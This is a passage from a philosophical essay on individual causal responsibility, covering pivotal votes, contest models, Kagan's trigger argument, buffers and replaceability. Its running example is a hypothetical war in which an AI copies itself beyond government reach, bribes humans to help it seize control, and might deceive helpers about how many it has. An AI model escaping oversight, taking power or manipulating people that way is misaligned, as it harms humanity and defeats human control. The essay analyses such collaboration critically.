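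The ratio is the same when the number of other voters is odd. Without this person's vote, Daisy can then be one vote behind or one vote ahead. Voting for her instead of abstaining matters only if she is one behind, because it creates a tie, which a coin toss settles. Voting for her instead of Donald matters in both cases, and each time it raises her chance of winning by 50 percentage points. In general, a person who joins a side moves the margin by one vote, and a person who switches sides moves it by two. Someone who was neutral should therefore halve both minimums, to u/N and 5u/N.

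The technician switches sides by taking the AI's offer if she would otherwise have disconnected her hall as the government asked. A foreigner with no part in the war who rents the AI a server only joins a side. Switching counts for twice as much as joining in an election, but it can count for far more than that in a very unequal struggle.

### Results that cluster on both sides of the threshold

Liron and Enoch (2023), in *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker than It* May Seem, accept Barnett's mathematics and attack the single-peak assumption. They describe elections in which a candidate, Daisy, is expected to get 52% of the vote but could easily get 48%, while 50% is unlikely:

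- The pollsters may have missed a whole group of voters. If they have, Daisy's true support is about 48%.
- A terrorist attack just before the election may turn 4% of voters against her, because they see her as the more dovish candidate.
- A guru tells 4% of the population how to vote, and he may change his mind.
- The forecast of a close race may itself bring out a minority that usually stays at home and supports her rival.

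Liron and Enoch also mention the journalist Nate Silver's forecast of the 2014 Senate elections, in which 52 Republican seats was the most likely result but 49 or 50 was more likely than 51. However, a dip in probability at 51 seats doesn't show a similar dip in the probabilities of vote totals in any particular state. Liron and Enoch do not estimate how often such dips occur.

How much a dip matters depends on how sharp the two peaks are. Suppose Daisy will get about 52% or about 48% of the vote, with a normally distributed error around either figure. If the standard deviation of that error is one percentage point, the density at 50% is still above 5, so the chance of a tie is more than 5/N. If the standard deviation is half a point, the chance falls to about 0.03/N. Barnett replied to Liron and Enoch that voters rarely know where the peaks are. A voter who thinks an attack could move anything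 from 1% to 7% of the vote has a forecast with a shallow dip or none. Liron and Enoch answered that people often know specific things about their own election, and that doubt about the shape of a forecast may differ in kind from ordinary doubt about who will win.

People also easily mistake an uncertain result for a close one. Neyman (2024), in *The value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election*, estimated that an extra vote for Kamala Harris in Pennsylvania had a 1 in 3 million chance of changing who became president. One reader later admitted that he had overrated the chance that Pennsylvania would be decisive, because he had heard the election was a toss-up and assumed it would be close. But *The Economist* had given Donald Trump a 20% chance of winning all seven swing states and Harris a 7% chance, and these sweeps were the two most likely combinations of swing-state results.

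The probability distribution of outcomes seems more likely to have two peaks, one at an easy win for each side, in a struggle with an AI than in an election. The struggle may depend on a few facts that nobody knows beforehand, such as whether the AI has already copied itself beyond the government's reach or whether a shutdown order will work, and the side they favour may win easily. Competition for the same undecided voters pulls elections towards close results, but a war need not have any similar force.

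Ord shows how to adjust the minimum for this. If a forecast mixes two scenarios, each with a single peak, the minimum depends on the upset probability within each scenario, not on the overall odds. Suppose there is about an 80% chance that the AI has copied itself. If it has, it wins with 99.9% probability, and otherwise the humans win with 99.9% probability. The observers' odds are still four to one, but the upset probability within each scenario is only 0.1%. Each of the 10,000 technicians is now guaranteed only a 1 in 10 million chance of being pivotal, 200 times less than before. With eight billion lives affected, that is still equivalent to imposing an AI victory on 800 people. If the humans had no chance in the first scenario and the AI had none in the second, the guaranteed minimum would be zero.

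Results are also lopsided when each defection prompts others, but then a landslide is no evidence that each person's choice was unimportant. The person who takes the total past the tipping point brings over everyone else, and the final count makes it look as if the result was never in doubt. The chance that one person decides the outcome depends on how close the early defections come to the tipping point before other people respond to them. Nobody has a record of past struggles with an AI from which to estimate this, so the choice between one peak and two has to rest on arguments like these.

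### How often elections turn on one vote

Researchers can check models of voting against election results. Mulligan and Hunter examined 16,577 contested elections to the US House of Representatives between 1898 and 1992. Only one had an official margin of a single vote, in New York's 36th district in 1910, where the Democrat won by 20,685 to 20,684. Of 40,036 elections to state legislatures between 1968 and 1989, most of them much smaller, two were ties and seven had a margin of one vote. About one in 100,000 votes in the House elections, and one in 15,000 in the state elections, went to a candidate who tied or won by one vote.

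These numbers, though small, are far too large for a fixed, known r. For an election with 100,000 voters and 61% support for the winner, roughly the averages in the House elections, the chance of such a close result under the coin-toss formula is about 1 in 10^1,080. The actual frequency was about 1 in 20,000. Mulligan and Hunter also found that for most election sizes, the frequency of one-vote margins falls roughly in proportion to the number of votes, as the 1/N rule predicts.

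Usher reports a similar check by the political scientist André Blais, who found one tie in 4,626 Canadian constituency elections between 1945 and 1997. Since an extra vote turns a tie into a victory only half the time, this suggests that turning out has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of changing the winner. Under the coin-toss model, the chance is 1 in 400 billion in a constituency of 100,000 where support is known to be 49%. Usher adds that if one vote has around a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing the result, a hundred like-minded people who promise one another to vote have about a 1 in 100 chance of changing it together. A hundred technicians who agreed to refuse to help the AI could reason the same way.

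No US presidential election has come down to one vote, so the chance that a single vote decides one has to be estimated from forecasts. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) used state polls from a week before the 2008 election. For each state, it multiplied the chance that a candidate would need the state to win by the chance that the state's vote would be tied in that case. It estimated that the average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the presidency, and that voters in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado had about a 1 in 10 million chance. The average is well above one divided by the number of voters, even though the presidential system gives many people, including most Californians, almost no chance.

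A close count does not always settle an election. Mulligan and Hunter looked up newspaper reports on the ten elections that were officially ties or had one-vote margins, and the latest count still showed that result in only five. In a 1978 race for the North Dakota senate, one recount had a candidate winning by one vote, and a second had the opponent winning by six. In Rhode Island the same year, officials held a new election two months after a tie.

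Ord explains that a single vote can matter even if lawyers and recounts decide close elections. Suppose that when the first count is within 500 votes either way, a candidate's chance of winning after the disputes rises steadily from 0 to 1 across the range. Each extra vote in that range then raises the chance of winning by a thousandth. The count is about a thousand times more likely to fall somewhere in the range than to be an exact tie, so the expected effect of a vote is roughly the same as if the first count were final.

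### Contests with no sharp threshold

Most wars have no number of soldiers or machines at which victory suddenly changes hands. Tullock, whose equations for joining a revolution also fit the defector, devised a simple model of contests in which every bit of strength changes the odds. If the stronger side has strength x and the weaker side has strength y, the stronger side's chance of winning is

P = x / (x + y)

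Suppose the AI's side has 9,500 units of strength, the humans have 500, and each person supplies one. The AI's chance of winning is 95%. If a neutral person joins the AI, its chance becomes 9,501/10,001, an increase of about 0.000005, or 1 in 200,000. If one of the humans' 500 supporters switches to the AI's side, its chance becomes 9,501/10,000, an increase of 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

The switch has twenty times the effect of joining, and almost all of that comes from leaving the humans' side. If the supporter just goes home, the AI's chance rises to 9,500/9,999, an increase of 0.000095, compared with 0.0001 if she switches. The humans therefore needed the defector much more than the AI does, even if she is right that the AI hardly needs her. A person who turns down the AI's money but gives up resisting does 95% of the damage she would have done by defecting.

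With T for the total strength on both sides, the general rules are simple. A neutral who joins the stronger side adds about (1 − P)/T to its chance, a person who leaves the weaker side adds about P/T, and a person who does both adds 1/T. The next table keeps the humans at 500 units and makes the AI steadily stronger:

| AI's strength | AI's chance of winning | Effect of a neutral joining the AI | Effect of switching to the AI |
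|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2,000 | 80% | 1 in 12,500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 9,500 | 95% | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 49,500 | 99% | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 50,000 |
| 499,500 | 99.9% | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 500,000 |

When the AI's chance of losing falls to a tenth of what it was, the effect of switching to its side from the weaker one also falls to about a tenth, but the effect of a neutral joining it falls to about a hundredth. The excuse is very nearly true for a neutral who joins a 99.9% favourite, leaving only the moral question of whether a 1 in 500 million chance of deciding the outcome matters. The effect is a thousand times larger for someone who abandons the weaker side.

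These figures depend on the formula, which is an assumption. A common variant squares both strengths before comparing them, which makes an advantage in strength count for more. With 10,000 units in all, the AI then needs only about 8,134 of them for a 95% chance of winning. A neutral who joins it raises that chance by about 1 in 86,000, and a person who switches sides raises it by about 1 in 16,000. So two people who agree on the odds and the size of the struggle can still disagree about δ if they disagree about how strength affects the chance of winning. The formulas also treat all units as alike, which is least realistic for people with rare skills or access.

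### What certainty would have to mean

The odds do limit the technician's effect. If the AI would win with probability P without her help, her help can add at most 1 − P. If P is 80%, the limit is 20 percentage points, which rules out almost nothing. The odds alone show that δ is below one in a billion only if P is above 99.9999999%. People who call a result certain seldom mean a probability that high, and a forecaster who rounds 99.97% up to 100% has not shown that the technician's effect is zero.

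δ is exactly zero only if the AI's chance of winning is the same whether she helps or refuses. In Tullock's model, this happens only if the humans would have no strength even with her on their side. With a sharp threshold, it happens if the other contributions cannot leave the total just short of it.

A forecast that assumes the technician will defect cannot establish either condition. Suppose that 9,999 units of strength are on the AI's side and she is the last person resisting. The AI's chance of winning is then 99.99%. Observers who are sure that she too will accept its offer can truthfully say that the AI is certain to win. But if she refuses, the humans keep one chance in 10,000.

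## Whether tiny or unlikely effects can be ignored

The last of the excuse's four claims is that tiny or unlikely effects can be ignored. The technician, for example, might accept that she has one chance in 10,000 of saving the human side but leave it out of her decision because it is so small. Glover and Parfit showed that ignoring such effects as a general rule leads to absurd results. A narrower defence, which has held up better, is that a person can sometimes know that the threshold is far away, and then her expected effect is much smaller than the average one. An AI's large lead could put a defector in this position, but he could not know that from the odds of victory alone.

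### One bean from every plate

In Glover's 1975 essay, a hundred bandits raid a hundred tribesmen, who each have a plate of a hundred baked beans for lunch. In the first raid, each bandit eats one plateful, so each has plainly taken somebody's lunch. A week later, each bandit takes one bean from every plate. Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) quotes Glover's description of the bandits leaving "pleased to have done no harm", since nobody can notice the loss of one bean. But all 10,000 beans are gone, and the tribesmen are as hungry as they were after the first raid.

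Glover concluded that harm of this kind should be divided among the people who cause it, not counted as zero. He called this the principle of divisibility. Each bandit took 100 beans, so each did as much harm as if he had eaten one whole lunch. According to the Pomona College summary, Glover meant the principle for what he called discrimination thresholds, where each act's effect is usually too small to measure. He contrasted these with absolute thresholds, such as a majority in an election.

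The technician's war could involve both kinds of effect. If every extra hall makes the AI's drones react slightly faster, her hall is like one of the beans. If the AI needs a certain number of halls to break a military code before dawn, there is an absolute threshold, and dividing the harm equally could give the wrong answer.

### Parfit's mistakes in moral mathematics

Parfit listed five errors of this sort in a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, discusses them under four headings: the "share-of-the-total" view, sets of acts, ignoring small chances, and ignoring small or imperceptible effects.

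On the share-of-the-total view, each contributor is responsible for an equal part of whatever the group achieves. The philosopher Shelly Kagan, in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), repeats a type of example that Parfit used against this view. Five people together save 25 lives, although four of them would have been enough. On this view each has saved five lives, so the fifth person was right to join in even though she could have saved somebody else instead. In fact her joining saved nobody, and the other person died. Similarly, a technician who gives the AI a hall it cannot use adds nothing to what the group achieves, however many other people helped.

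Ignoring small chances goes wrong when many people do it. Suppose a million technicians each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, and each ignores it. If they all go ahead, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%.

Some decision theories tell people to ignore possibilities that are unlikely enough. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls this discounting and notes that it solves some hard problems. For instance, a morality with absolute prohibitions can guide people in risky situations only if they may ignore very small chances of breaking one. But a defector who relies on discounting has to say where the cut-off is, and why he may apply it to his own act when a million similar acts together are almost sure to exceed it. A cut-off of one in a million would not help a technician whose chance of having an effect is one in 10,000.

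Parfit's best-known case about imperceptible effects is the harmless torturers. In Kagan's version, a thousand people each control one switch on a machine wired to a victim. He feels nothing when every switch is off and is in agony when every switch is on, but a single switch changes the current too little for him to notice. If 777 other people have flipped theirs, the 778th seems to do him no harm. Parfit held that imperceptible harms exist and that they count. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agreed that people should not ignore such effects, but found Parfit's three main arguments "highly questionable", and later philosophers have looked for better arguments.

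### Kagan's argument from triggers

Kagan tried to show that ordinary reasoning about expected effects handles all these cases. His main example is a shopper who buys a chicken from a butcher. The butcher doesn't order a new chicken after each sale, but he might order a crate of 25 after every 25 sales. The argument goes like this:

1. The butcher has to keep up with demand, so at some number of sales, one more sale triggers a new order.
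2. If he orders after every T sales, he orders about T chickens, because he wants neither to run out nor to throw meat away.
3. The shopper has no idea how many other people will buy chickens, so for all she knows, the day's total is equally likely to be at any distance from the next trigger.
4. She therefore has a one in T chance of causing the suffering of T more chickens.
5. So the expected effect of her purchase is the suffering of one chicken, whatever T is.

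If the chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating it, she should not buy it, even though her purchase will probably change nothing.

The technician can reason the same way about how deadly the war will be. Suppose that the AI can use halls only in complete groups of 100, and that each group lets it destroy one more town, killing 500 people. If 3,740 other technicians accept its offer, her hall makes no difference. If 3,799 accept, hers completes the 38th group, and 500 more people die. She doesn't know the last two digits, so the chance that they are 99 is one in 100, and the expected effect of accepting is five deaths. This is also the average effect, since 3,800 helpers would cause 19,000 deaths, or five each.

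It makes no difference whether she accepts early or late because, as Kagan points out, her effect depends on the final size of the group. If exactly 3,800 people accept, each of them is pivotal, since any one refusal would have saved a town, but if 3,801 accept, none of them is.

A more general version of the argument does not need evenly spaced thresholds. Write H(k) for the total harm if k people help. A person who joins k others adds H(k + 1) − H(k). Adding up these differences for every k from 0 to n − 1 cancels everything except H(n) − H(0). So if all n values of k are equally likely, one person's expected effect is

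[H(n) − H(0)] / n

which is exactly the average effect, wherever the thresholds are. The philosopher Allan Gibbard used similar reasoning in 1971 about people who cheat on gas rationing.

The argument now depends on the assumption that all values of k are equally likely, which Kagan allows can be false. In his example, the shopper gets proof that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens that day and that the butcher orders in multiples of 25. Hers would be the 67th purchase, so she knows it will harm no chicken. Partial information can lower or raise the technician's expected effect. It falls to zero if she learns that between 3,700 and 3,749 others will accept, and it doubles to ten deaths if she learns that the number is equally likely to be anything from 3,780 to 3,829.

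### Cases in which no single act seems to trigger anything

The harmless torturers are a harder case, because no single switch seems to cause any extra pain. Kagan argues that at least one switch must make a difference the victim can feel. Suppose someone turns the switches on one at a time and asks the victim after each whether he is in pain. He answers no when every switch is off and yes when every switch is on, so his answer must change somewhere in between, perhaps only from a confident no to a hesitant one. At that point, Kagan says, one more switch has changed how he feels.

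Barnett's *No Free Lunch* summarises two of Nefsky's objections to Kagan's argument, from her *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011). First, a victim's answers may not perfectly match his sensations. Second, without those answers, Kagan is treating an old puzzle about vague words as if it were a simple proof. In that puzzle, pulling out one hair never seems to make a man bald, though pulling out all of them does. Many philosophers deny that this proves baldness begins at an exact number of hairs.

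*Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), a blog post by Richard Yetter Chappell, quotes Nefsky on two cases. In the first, which comes from Kagan, every angler in a village takes an extra fish and the stock can no longer replenish itself. Kagan thought that one fish too many triggers the collapse, but Nefsky suggests that there may be no particular fish whose removal makes a healthy stock unhealthy. In the second case, which is her own, someone raises a voltage by a billionth of a volt at a time, and a meter that registers only whole kilovolts eventually jumps from 0 to 1. Nefsky thinks some mechanical or environmental disturbance probably explains why it jumped at that moment, so it might have jumped even without the last tiny increase.

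Chappell answers that "healthy" is a vague word for something that comes in degrees. Each missing fish may leave the stock slightly less able to recover, even if nobody can say exactly when it stops being healthy. As for the meter, there was some lowest voltage at which it would have jumped, given the disturbance that actually occurred. So one of the increases made the difference, even if it was not the last.

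Barnett avoids the dispute about vagueness with a thought experiment. Ten thousand thirsty travellers stand on a staircase, one on each of its 10,000 steps. The canteen on the first step holds one drop of water, the next holds two, and so on up to a full pint. The traveller at the bottom suggests that she go to the top while everyone else moves down one step. If one drop never affects anybody's suffering, the move harms no one and helps her a great deal, so total suffering falls. But there is still one traveller on each step. If they made the move 10,000 times, everyone would be back where they started, yet suffering would have to have fallen every time, which is impossible, so one drop must sometimes affect someone's suffering.

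Some critics have questioned Barnett's assumption about adding up the welfare of a group. Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, gives a version with a single victim. One fair lottery sets a pain machine to a level from 0 to 999, and another sets it to a level from 1 to 1,000. Each level from 1 to 999 has the same chance in both, so the second lottery differs only in replacing a one in a thousand chance of no pain with a one in a thousand chance of horrible pain. That makes it clearly worse. Yet someone could pair up the results so that the second lottery's level is always one higher than the first's. It follows that either some single step makes the victim worse off, or an act can be wrong even though it is certain not to make him worse off. A torturer who has no idea how many others will flip their switches gives his victim the worse lottery by flipping his own.

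The vagueness of "control of the country" does little to excuse a defector. The phrase is probably as vague as "healthy", so there may be no exact number of halls at which the AI gains control. But deaths come in whole numbers, and a resistance movement's chance of survival can change by small amounts. In Tullock's model of contests, every unit of strength changes the odds slightly, so no threshold has to be reached before help makes a difference.

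### Outcomes that cannot be precisely ranked

A different difficulty arises when two outcomes are so unlike that neither is better, yet they are not exactly equal. In *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, Hedden alters the torture machine so that each switch makes the pain slightly more intense but also changes it from throbbing to burning or back again. If a slightly stronger pain of one kind is neither better nor worse than a weaker pain of the other, then no switch on its own makes the outcome worse, even though a thousand switches take the victim from almost no pain to agony.

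In a war, one more hall might end the fighting a few minutes sooner, saving some soldiers, but might also leave the AI's rule slightly harsher. It may be impossible to say whether adding the hall makes things better or worse, but after thousands of such steps the outcome is plainly much worse.

Philosophers disagree about what a person may do in such a case. One principle, which Miriam Schoenfield defends, permits flipping the switch because doing so is certain not to produce a worse outcome. Hedden shows that a rival theory, Prospectism, forbids it if the person has no idea how many others will flip theirs. Prospectism considers every consistent way of filling in the missing rankings and permits an act only if it has the highest expected value on at least one of them. On each, the intermediate outcomes cancel, as in the formula above, leaving a one in n chance of the worst outcome in place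 of the best. Prospectism would allow the person to flip her switch if she knew exactly how many others would flip theirs, so the defector again needs to know what other people will do.

### Budolfson's buffers

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that people often do have this knowledge. In his main example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sells more than 18,000, he will print 25,000 the next month. By Kagan's reasoning, buying one shirt should lead Richard to print about one more. But a customer who knows these facts can see that the real effect is close to zero.

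If Richard's sales follow a normal distribution with an average of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 500, the chance that exactly 18,000 other people buy shirts is about 1 in 80 billion. Even with 5,000 extra shirts at stake, the expected effect of a purchase is less than a ten-millionth of a shirt.

The unsold shirts are a buffer, which absorbs small changes before they reach a threshold. Budolfson finds similar buffers in the meat trade. Shops can sell leftover meat for dog food, and ranchers tend to raise as many cattle as their land and budget allow, even if the price changes slightly. He argues that a buffer can be small if it is reliable, and compares this to an election in which voters have very good information that one candidate is ahead. Kagan's third step would then be false, because the shopper is not equally likely to be at every distance from the trigger.

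Hedden replies that a buffer moves the thresholds without removing them, and that reaching a rarer threshold usually has a larger effect. To conclude that her effect is close to zero, a shopper would need to know roughly where the thresholds are and how many other people will buy. Budolfson supplied both numbers for the T-shirts, but Hedden doubts that even industry experts could do so for chickens over the long run. He makes two concessions that matter for a struggle with an AI: polls can give voters this knowledge when a race is not close, and a person who knows neither number might still know that they are far apart, if someone like Richard has arranged things that way.

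Chappell adds, in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences*, that buffers are an excuse only if other people's behaviour is stable or predictable. Someone who is thinking of changing her habits for moral reasons should suspect that others are doing the same. Even a slight doubt about how others will behave can account for nearly all of the expected effect. If there is a 1% chance that Richard's shirts become a craze, with sales equally likely to be any number from 10,000 to 30,000, the expected effect of buying a shirt rises to 1/400 of a shirt. That is still small, but it is about 40,000 times the earlier figure.

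*Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits* (Nye, Youngman and Williams, 2024) argues that people can never in practice be certain that an outcome is beyond their influence. A good buffer therefore weakens the reason to help but doesn't remove it. One of the paper's examples also shows that a cause's chance of success is different from how much one helper changes that chance. A worker can help to organise a union on either of two shifts. The day shift needs three organisers, and either three others will come forward or none will. The night shift needs four, and there is an even chance that three others will volunteer. Either shift has a 50% chance of success if she joins it, but her help can make a difference only on the night shift, where it is decisive half the time.

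Counting every tiny chance may seem to make too many acts wrong. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, compares Ms. Lavish, who drives a large car along a scenic road most Sundays for fun, with Ms. Green, who hardly ever drives but occasionally goes to the woods to hike. If the two trips produce the same emissions and the same benefit, we cannot call only one of them wrong on the basis of expected effects. By the same reasoning, a baker who sells the technician her lunch might do wrong by very slightly raising the AI's chance of winning. Nye and his co-authors answer that an act is not wrong just because we have most reason to avoid it, since whether it is wrong may also depend on whether it deserves blame.

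### A large lead as a buffer

An AI with a large lead resembles Richard with his unsold shirts. Suppose that there are 10,000 halls besides the technician's, that the AI will win if at least 4,000 halls stay connected, and that the best estimate is that 6,000 of the others will. The lead is 2,000 halls. How much it excuses depends on how accurate the estimate is. The table assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution:

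| Standard deviation of the estimate, in halls | AI's chance of winning | Chance that the technician's hall decides who wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2,380 | 80% | 1 in 8,500 |
| 1,220 | 95% | 1 in 12,000 |
| 860 | 99% | 1 in 32,000 |
| 650 | 99.9% | 1 in 190,000 |
| 300 | over 99.999999% | 1 in 3.4 trillion |

In the last row, Budolfson's objection fully works, and the technician can truthfully say that her hall will have practically no effect on who wins. In the first row, the lead is just as large but hardly helps her. If the number of halls will decide the war, informed people who put the AI's chance of winning at 80% cannot also be confident that the lead will hold.

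The AI can have a buffer even while the humans keep a 20% chance of winning, for instance if that chance depends on a flaw in the AI's weapons and not on the halls. A defector who knew this could rely on the buffer even though the war was still undecided. He would need to know what the war depends on, how much of it the AI requires and how much it will get from other people, and his errors would have to be small compared with the gap between those two amounts.

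People who are sure that the AI will win may know none of this. Those who are sure because it thinks faster than humans and can copy itself have a reason to think it will probably win, but they don't know how much help it needs. Richard's customer has years of sales figures to go on, but nobody has records of earlier wars against an AI. Those who are sure because they expect nearly everyone to defect are making assumptions about choices that the technician and her colleagues haven't made yet. But someone who has seen the AI destroy the last means of resistance, or who can check that it irreversibly controls 9,000 halls when it needs only 4,000, does have the knowledge that Budolfson's objection requires. That person can correctly say that helping the AI won't change who wins.

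A defector might also argue from Hedden's second concession that a competent AI would recruit many more helpers than it needs. This is plausible, particularly if the AI pays only after it wins, because a fortune may then cost it so little that it can promise one even to people who will probably be useless. A large reward promised for after victory is therefore weaker evidence that a helper matters than a smaller one paid in advance. But the AI would recruit extra helpers because it was unsure how much help it would need, and the helpers cannot see how many extra there are. If they ask, the AI has a motive to exaggerate the number, since people who think their help is harmless may sell it for less.

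Even if the AI's lead is so reliable that one person's help won't change who wins, that help may still change other results, such as how many people die. In the example of the towns, the AI might be certain to win with either 3,700 or 3,800 halls, but every further hundred halls would still lead to 500 more deaths. A technician who knew that the AI would win, but knew nothing about how many others were helping, would still cause five deaths on average by accepting.

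## The argument that someone else would do it anyway

Even if leaving a hall connected would certainly lead to deaths, the technician who left it connected can say that a colleague would have done the same in her place. A person's action can decide the whole war even if someone else would have taken it. Suppose the AI can win only if somebody opens a particular gate tonight, and ten guards know the code. One guard opens it and the other nine do nothing, so her choice is pivotal. But if a second guard was ready to open the gate as soon as she refused, her marginal contribution is zero.

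The excuse is sound for that guard, at least as a claim about effects, but replacement is rarely so complete. A substitute may not appear, or may arrive late, do the work badly or leave some other job undone. The first person's help adds whatever the AI would have lost in these ways.

### The weapons scientist and George the chemist

The main example in Glover's 1975 essay is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else will do it if he does not. Glover points out that the same argument would excuse working as a hired killer or running a gas chamber, since someone else can always be found to do it. Yet he thinks anyone who judges acts by their consequences will find the argument very hard to answer.

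He thinks asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't answer the argument. The philosopher David Lyons had argued that a proper description of an act must include everything that affects its results. So the question becomes what would happen if every scientist took such a job when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it, and the answer is the same as for one scientist.

Glover looks instead at side effects. A scientist who turns down the job can choose more useful research, whereas the other candidates may not care whether their work is useful. His refusal may make weapons work slightly less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and secretly works slowly, he must keep up a lie for years, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. But Glover admits that these effects can be too weak to settle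 the matter, for example if the scientist has no influence, a large family to support and little chance of other work.

*Against Utilitarianism*, an extract from a 1973 book by the philosopher Bernard Williams, describes a case in which taking an objectionable job would do some good. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor, he has small children, and the strain of his wife's job is harming the family. An older chemist can get him a post in a laboratory that studies chemical warfare, which George opposes. If he refuses, the post will go to a man without such scruples, who will probably pursue the research "with greater zeal". If only consequences matter, George should accept, because his family will be better off and the research will go more slowly.

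Williams thinks this is the wrong answer, but in *Utilitarianism for and against* he rejects the easy ways of avoiding it. George is too obscure to set a precedent. Nor can a utilitarian give much weight to George's distress at taking the job, because if taking it is best, a utilitarian must consider the distress irrational. Williams objects instead to what he calls negative responsibility, the idea that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. On that view, George must work on chemical weapons because another man is enthusiastic about them. Williams argues that if George has built his life around opposing such things, telling him to set that aside whenever doing so would produce better results is an "attack on his integrity".

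Glover replied that people can overrule a strong moral feeling without losing their integrity. Someone may feel revulsion at experiments on animals, think about what the research achieves, and decide that the first reaction was excessive. He also thought that keeping one's hands clean can be self-indulgent when other people suffer as a result.

Both sides' arguments are weaker when applied to the defector than when applied to George. The case for George's taking the job depends on his doing it with less zeal than his rival would, but an AI that pays for results gives its helpers a reason to be zealous. Williams's objection applies to people with deep commitments, so it gives the technician a reason to refuse, even if she is replaceable, only if opposing the AI is one of her deep commitments.

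### Calculating what remains after replacement

Let F be the full effect of a person's help, compared with nobody's providing it. Let a be the chance that another person steps in if she refuses, and g the gap between her help and the replacement's, including anything lost through delay. Her marginal contribution is

(1 − a)F + ag

Take again the hall that raises the AI's chance of winning from 70% to 80%, so that F is ten percentage points. If the technician refuses, there is now an 80% chance that a colleague will reconnect the hall. He would need three hours to do it, however, and by then it would add only seven points, so g is three. Her marginal contribution is

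0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.4 percentage points

Although someone would very probably replace her, nearly half of the full effect remains. She would still add three points even if the colleague were certain to step in. Her contribution is zero if a is 1 and g is 0, as with the guard at the gate.

In George's case g is negative, because his rival would do more for the weapons programme than he would. If the technician's colleague were certain to step in at once, and would also give the AI a second hall worth two points, the technician would lower the AI's chance of winning by two points if she accepted. She would need to know a lot about her colleague to rely on this.

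### Where the replacement comes from

A replacement may have to leave another job. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, called this the Iteration Effect. One person's decision can set off a chain of replacements, and its consequences include every step. Suppose the person who takes over the technician's hall was already guarding a relay station for the AI, a task worth four points. A third helper leaves a warehouse worth one point to guard the station, and nobody takes over the warehouse. If both replacements do their new jobs as well as the people they replace would have, the AI loses one point because the technician refused.

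If one helper refuses, an AI that can reassign the others will leave its least important task undone. The refusal barely affects an AI with idle helpers, but when every helper is doing something vital, even the least important task may matter a great deal. The AI could also replace the technician with someone who was fighting against it, in which case her refusal leaves the humans with one less defender, unless she takes his place.

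Refusals also affect the price of help. The article 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* uses the standard model of supply and demand to ask how many extra jobs one more willing worker creates. The newcomer pushes wages down slightly, so employers hire a little more and some other workers leave. The average number of extra jobs is

D / (S + D)

where S is how strongly the number of willing workers responds to pay, and D is how strongly the number that employers want responds. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, uses the same ratio to divide the gains between workers and employers. If S and D are equal, one more worker adds half a job. If workers respond three times as strongly as employers, the newcomer adds a quarter of a job.

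The 80,000 Hours article estimates that a person who enters a field adds close to zero workers where licences or training places are limited, less than half a worker in fields such as banking and consultancy, perhaps between half a worker and one in charities, and close to one in highly specialised work. In a comment under Kuhn's post, Todd put the usual range at 0.2 to 0.8. By the same reasoning, someone who leaves the market removes that fraction of a worker, and those who remain can charge slightly more.

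Kuhn thinks some employers have no queue of substitutes. His example is the trading firm Jane Street, which he says hires as many qualified people as it can find, so a person who joins takes nobody else's place. Another commenter objected that such a firm must set its hiring standard somehow, and would probably lower it over time if good applicants became scarcer, which would partly make up for the loss.

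An AI at war might be willing to pay almost anything to fill a post. D is then close to zero, and a refusal mainly makes the next helper more expensive. The extra expense may matter little to an AI that pays only after it wins. But if people doubt that it will pay, doubling the reward may attract few new helpers, and the post may stay empty.

### Replaceability in career choice

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), the philosopher William MacAskill applies the argument to the ethics of careers. He imagines Sophie, a graduate who could save ten lives a week as a doctor for a charity. If she turned the job down, the charity would hire someone slightly less efficient, who would save nine, so by taking it she would save only one more life a week. If she took a highly paid job and gave most of her income away, very probably no one else would have made those donations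 in her place. MacAskill concludes that she would do more good by earning and giving.

MacAskill extends this to some harmful industries. If Sophie refuses a job as an engineer at a petrochemical company, another engineer will take it, probably one who cares less about emissions. If she accepts and donates her salary, nobody is worse off and some people are much better off. He compares her to Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately kept them inefficient, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

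This does little to excuse the defector, who keeps the reward and has promised the AI useful work. MacAskill also requires either that nobody be made worse off or that any harm be an unintended side effect, but the AI is rewarding the defector for helping to defeat the humans. MacAskill explicitly declines to defend careers such as hit man or concentration camp guard.

MacAskill accepts Williams's point about George but thinks that integrity can sometimes favour unpleasant work. Friedrich Engels hated his job at a capitalist firm but kept it to pay for Karl Marx's research. Someone who takes a job to further her deepest commitment has not betrayed it. A defector cannot use this defence if he wants the humans to win but helps the AI for a reward he means to spend on himself.

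Sophie's example also overstated how fully people are replaced. When MacAskill estimated the effect of a typical graduate in charity work, he assumed that only half of the benefit would happen anyway, compared with nine tenths in Sophie's case. In an early article, *The replaceability effect*, 80,000 Hours had told would-be bankers that plenty of people would take their place, while accepting that some harm would remain. The organisation later apologised for sometimes oversimplifying the idea, including when presenting it as a partial defence of harmful jobs.

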